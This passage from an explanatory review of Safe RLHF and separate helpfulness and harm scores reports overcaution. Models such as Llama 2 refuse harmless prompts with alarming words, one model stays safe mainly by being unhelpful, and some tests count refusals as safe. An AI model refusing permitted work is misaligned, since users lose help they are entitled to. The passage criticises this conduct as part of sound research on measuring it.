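A chatbot that refuses every request would satisfy almost any limit on harm, but it would earn little reward for helpfulness. Safe RLHF also reduces the weight on harm once the average harm score is below the limit. The large gain in helpfulness suggests that the final chatbot did not simply learn to refuse.

Models can still refuse too often on sensitive subjects. With more safety data, Llama 2 became more cautious about harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a request about a dessert called "sex in a pan". *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) examined a model's answers to safety prompts from the Safe RLHF data. The model stayed safe largely by being unhelpful, and more than 30% of its answers got the lowest helpfulness score, 1 out of 5. Generating up to 64 answers per prompt didn't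 produce better ones.

A test that counts every refusal as safe would miss this problem. *IndicSafe* (2026) counts refusals separately in a test of ten models in 12 South Asian languages. It classifies 50.5% of answers as safe, 18.7% as unsafe, 18.4% as refusals and 12.4% as ambiguous. Counting refusals as safe would raise the safe share to 68.9%, and a model could raise it further by refusing more harmless requests.

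Refusing often doesn't make a chatbot safe either. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Kimi-K2.5 refused 31.7% of requests and DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 11.9%, yet 28.4% of Kimi-K2.5's answers were unsafe, compared with 23.6% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Limiting refusals of harmless requests would require separate labels, because neither a low harm score nor a low reward shows whether a refusal was justified.

### When a second score is worth collecting

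Separate scores take more work to collect, and they don't always help. In *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) calculate how many noisy measurements it takes to find the best of several options. They compare measuring every quality of an option at once with measuring one quality at a time.

Measuring two qualities at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, can at most halve the number of trials. This happens when one answer is better than the other by the same amount on both qualities and the aim is to confirm that it is better on both. If harmlessness has strict priority and the answers differ on it, measuring helpfulness as well saves no trials, because it can't change the result. The theory covers simple repeated choices with random errors, not RLHF. It also doesn't compare two separate scores with one overall vote, so it is more about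 the effort of collecting the scores than the damage from merging them.

A limit on harm like Safe RLHF's differs from strict priority because helpfulness decides between any two answers that are harmless enough. Both scores are therefore useful for many pairs, including most of those in Safe RLHF's third round, where 83% of pairs had two harmless answers.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives another reason to keep the scores separate. In its mathematical model, a single merged reward works well when the balance between goals is fixed and matches the balance used in training. Separate scores are more valuable when that balance changes. For example, a developer who wants a stricter limit on harm for children than for doctors can set both limits using the same cost model. With only overall votes, the developer would have to collect new votes.
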